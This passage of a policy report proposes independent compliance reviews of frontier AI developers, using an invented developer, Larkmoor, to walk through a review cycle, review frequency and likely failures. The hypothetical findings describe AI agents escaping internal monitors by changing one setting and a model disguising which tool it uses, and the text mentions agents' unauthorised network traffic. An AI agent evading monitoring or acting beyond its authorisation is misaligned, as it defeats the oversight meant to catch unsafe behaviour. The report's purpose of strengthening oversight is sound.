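| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Not settled | Developers and investors, through a pool | The developer's own answers | Answers, judgements and replies | The judgement stays public |

### What counts as compliance?

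Homewood and colleagues, including Jonas Schuett, break the design of a compliance review into six questions: who conducts it, what information the reviewer considers, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, how the findings should affect development and release, and when to hold the review. For each question, they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

A review body can handle vague commitments better if it can give more than a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose an invented developer, Larkmoor, promises in its safety framework to test every model "before significant internal use". Forty of its engineers then use a new model for nine days before the tests begin, and Larkmoor says forty people out of three thousand isn't significant. A reviewer limited to yes or no must either accept this or accuse Larkmoor of breaking its word, although the framework never defined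 "significant". In the FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audit, the auditor says whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. Here the auditor could report the forty users and nine days and ask Larkmoor to define the term.

An accounting firm could establish those dates but might not know whether the tests were any good, while an AI evaluation group might be able to judge the tests but struggle to establish the dates. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could work together. Reviewers should also use several kinds of evidence, because staff may hold things back out of loyalty, nerves or legal caution. If the engineers remember starting after the tests, reviewers can check the system's logs for an earlier start.

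What is published about a review can range from nothing to a detailed report. Larkmoor's customers would learn almost nothing from a bare statement that a review took place, and they might find it more reassuring than they should.

Reviewers have to judge a weak framework against an outside standard. The FRONTIER Act would set one by requiring enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is permissive if read literally. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion dollars in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion, so a model with $10 billion in expected benefits could pass. Honest reviewers could also reach opposite conclusions if they disagreed about the benefits.

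ARI would have a regulator set minimum standards that could never lower the existing level of safety. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of everyone. This would prevent companies from quietly weakening their commitments, but it could discourage a developer from announcing a costly new safeguard that it might want to drop later.

### One review cycle

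Suppose Larkmoor and four rivals each sign a separate contract with a standing panel of seven experts. The contracts refer to a common standard that no developer can change alone, give a team of embedded evaluators access to each company, and provide for a review every six months. The table describes one review of Larkmoor in 2028.

| Date | Step | Taken from treaty practice | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
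| 1 February | Larkmoor submits its risk report | The reviewed party reports on itself | The panel gets the full text and the public a redacted one |
| 11 February | The panel sends 25 questions | The list of issues | Embedded evaluators help to write them |
| 25 February | Larkmoor's answers and shadow reports are due | Outside groups submit their own accounts | Employees can also write to the panel in confidence |
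| 8 and 9 March | Hearing | Officials answer questions in public | The second day is closed, for trade secrets and security |
| 31 March | The panel publishes its findings | Concluding observations, with a few priorities | Larkmoor can correct facts beforehand, and its reply appears alongside |
| 14 April | Larkmoor publishes its plan | A written reply to the priorities | Two weeks, not three years |
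| 21 April | The panel comments on the plan | An assessment of the reply | One week, and no letter grades |
| 30 June | Follow-up | A check on the priority recommendations | Evaluators test the changes themselves |
| 1 August | Next risk report | The cycle repeats | Six months, not eight years |

Larkmoor reports that its monitors cover 98 per cent of what its AI agents do inside the company. The panel asks what total that percentage is based on, and Larkmoor answers that it counted activity from its standard coding tool. A university group can't see Larkmoor's systems, but it submits a shadow report showing that the public version of the model can disguise which tool it is using. An employee tells the panel in confidence that one research cluster has no monitoring.

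At the public hearing, Larkmoor's head of safety explains that the cluster is exempt because monitoring slowed experiments. In the closed session, the evaluators show that an agent can escape the monitors by changing one setting. The panel concludes that the monitors cover 71 per cent of agent activity. It prioritises three recommendations: monitor the exempt cluster, fix the setting, and train no new model on the cluster until both are done.

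Larkmoor accepts the first two. It rejects the third because stopping would delay its next model by five weeks, and offers to have engineers check a sample of the agents' work each day instead. On 21 April the panel says the sample is too small and recommends doubling it. On 30 June the evaluators repeat their test, and this time the monitors catch the agent. Larkmoor has not enlarged the sample, so the panel refers that point to the board's safety committee. Larkmoor must address it at the start of its August report.

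The panel would publish its findings 59 days after receiving the report. Germany waited almost twenty months for its findings in 2021. The panel could be faster partly because it would review five developers instead of 173 states, but it would also need paid members and full-time staff, because unpaid experts who meet three times a year couldn't keep to these dates.

The treaty committees have no real equivalent of the closed session when they question governments. The public can't check what happens there, and Larkmoor will try to move awkward questions into it. The panel could limit this by publishing a list of the subjects it discussed in private, with the reason for each.

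### How often should reviews take place?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median stay at the top of its capability index was about seven weeks. At that rate, the year between annual reviews would include about seven changes of leader, though a few long stays would reduce that number. The next table also shows how much longer the tasks that AI can complete would become if their length kept doubling every four months.

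| Time between reviews | Changes of leader | Growth in task length | Reviews a year for five developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 7.4 | 8 times | 5 |
| Six months | 3.7 | 2.8 times | 10 |
| Three months | 1.9 | 1.7 times | 20 |

Even Larkmoor's review takes more than eight weeks from report to findings. If its model led the index on 1 February, another would probably have overtaken it by the end of March. The findings would come too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model, but they would still be useful if they concerned practices that outlast it, such as monitoring and decision-making.

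Fixed dates let the panel compare one review with the next, and they prevent the developer from postponing a review when it expects bad news. But they also give the developer time to tidy up beforehand. If reports are six months apart, a problem that appears at a random time comes three months before the next report on average, and the findings take about two months more.

Event-triggered reviews can be much faster. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a large increase in capability, new tools for internal agents, changes to monitoring, or a serious incident. ARI's proposal adapts the system that American public companies use to report financial news. Developers would have to file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI was automating their research and notify the government within four business days of discovering a material change. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers seven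 days to report that new information has invalidated an earlier finding.

All of these depend on someone recognising the event. OpenAI took about two months to understand its agents' unauthorised traffic, so a four-day reporting period that begins at discovery might not have started until July.

Continuous review reduces that dependence, because evaluators can look for problems the company hasn't noticed. METR sent one researcher to Anthropic for the March pilot, but the arrangement announced in October 2026 covers six METR employees. Teams of that size at five developers would need 30 people. People who share an office for years may also become reluctant to criticise one another. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluators' co-workers outside the company check their conclusions from time to time. They still favour continuous review because the technology is changing quickly.

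Each of the three approaches suits a different part of the review. Larkmoor's governance changes slowly enough for a hearing every six months, its monitoring needs evaluators who are always present, and a new model should trigger its own review. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar combination. They would also attach conditions to every finding, and the finding would expire when those conditions no longer held. For example, the panel's 71 per cent figure would lapse if Larkmoor opened another research cluster.

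A review before release could delay a model. The maximum review period in Hassabis's plan is thirty days, about 60 per cent of the time a developer typically spends in the lead. A mistaken provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days. If every developer had to wait thirty days, their ranking would change little, but a developer that waited alone could lose most of its time in the lead. Evaluators could avoid some of the delay by testing versions of the model while training continues.

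Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. If building took less time with each generation and checking took more, reviewers would be carrying unanswered questions from one model to the next. The comparison wouldn't show whether a model was safe, because how long a check takes doesn't show how good it is.

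### Likely failures and what it costs to prevent them

Developers may submit boilerplate, because vague sentences are safer in court than precise ones. The panel can ask for figures that evaluators can verify, such as the share of computing power that AI agents use for research on their own, or the share of the agents' work that a person has examined. Checking is expensive. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they had to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and Charnock and colleagues put the cost of the AI used in the investigation at roughly $400,000. Companies will also learn to improve whichever figures the panel watches, so the panel would have to change them occasionally, which makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

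Funding can make reviewers cautious even if nobody threatens them. Pooling contributions breaks the direct link between a company and its reviewer, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would let no contributor supply more than 20 per cent. That limit requires at least five contributors, so if only the five developers paid, the fund could not meet it if one left. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also charge large investors, but many of them own shares in AI companies and want those shares to rise. Government money would solve this problem but expose the panel to political pressure.

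Reviewers may also hope for a job at a company they review. Banning such moves for a year or two would help, but it would make reviewers harder to recruit in a field with few experts.

A panel with access to every leading developer would know more about frontier AI than any one of them, which would make it an obvious target for spies. To reduce this risk, the panel can assign a separate team to each developer and have evaluators work on company computers and leave their notes on the premises. But teams that can't share details will find it harder to notice that two companies have the same weakness. A company that controls the notes also has an advantage in any dispute about what the evaluators saw. An independent custodian could hold a sealed copy of the notes, but this would add another place from which they could leak.

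If a developer ignores the findings, the panel can keep a public list of unresolved recommendations and take the most serious to a named executive, then the board and finally the government. It should escalate sparingly, because each escalation gives employees another reason to be guarded with evaluators. Stronger powers don't guarantee that a reviewer will act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers and had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023.

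The hardest failure to prevent is a developer leaving. Nguyen and colleagues recommend agreements that bind companies to provide money and access for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either one. Insurers, cloud providers and large customers could also insist that a developer stay under review, although competing cloud providers would need antitrust advice before agreeing to do this together. The stricter the terms for leaving, the fewer developers will sign. Requiring a year's notice may be a reasonable compromise. If Larkmoor decided to leave, the panel would have time to publish two more sets of findings, and legislators could read them before deciding whether to make the review compulsory.
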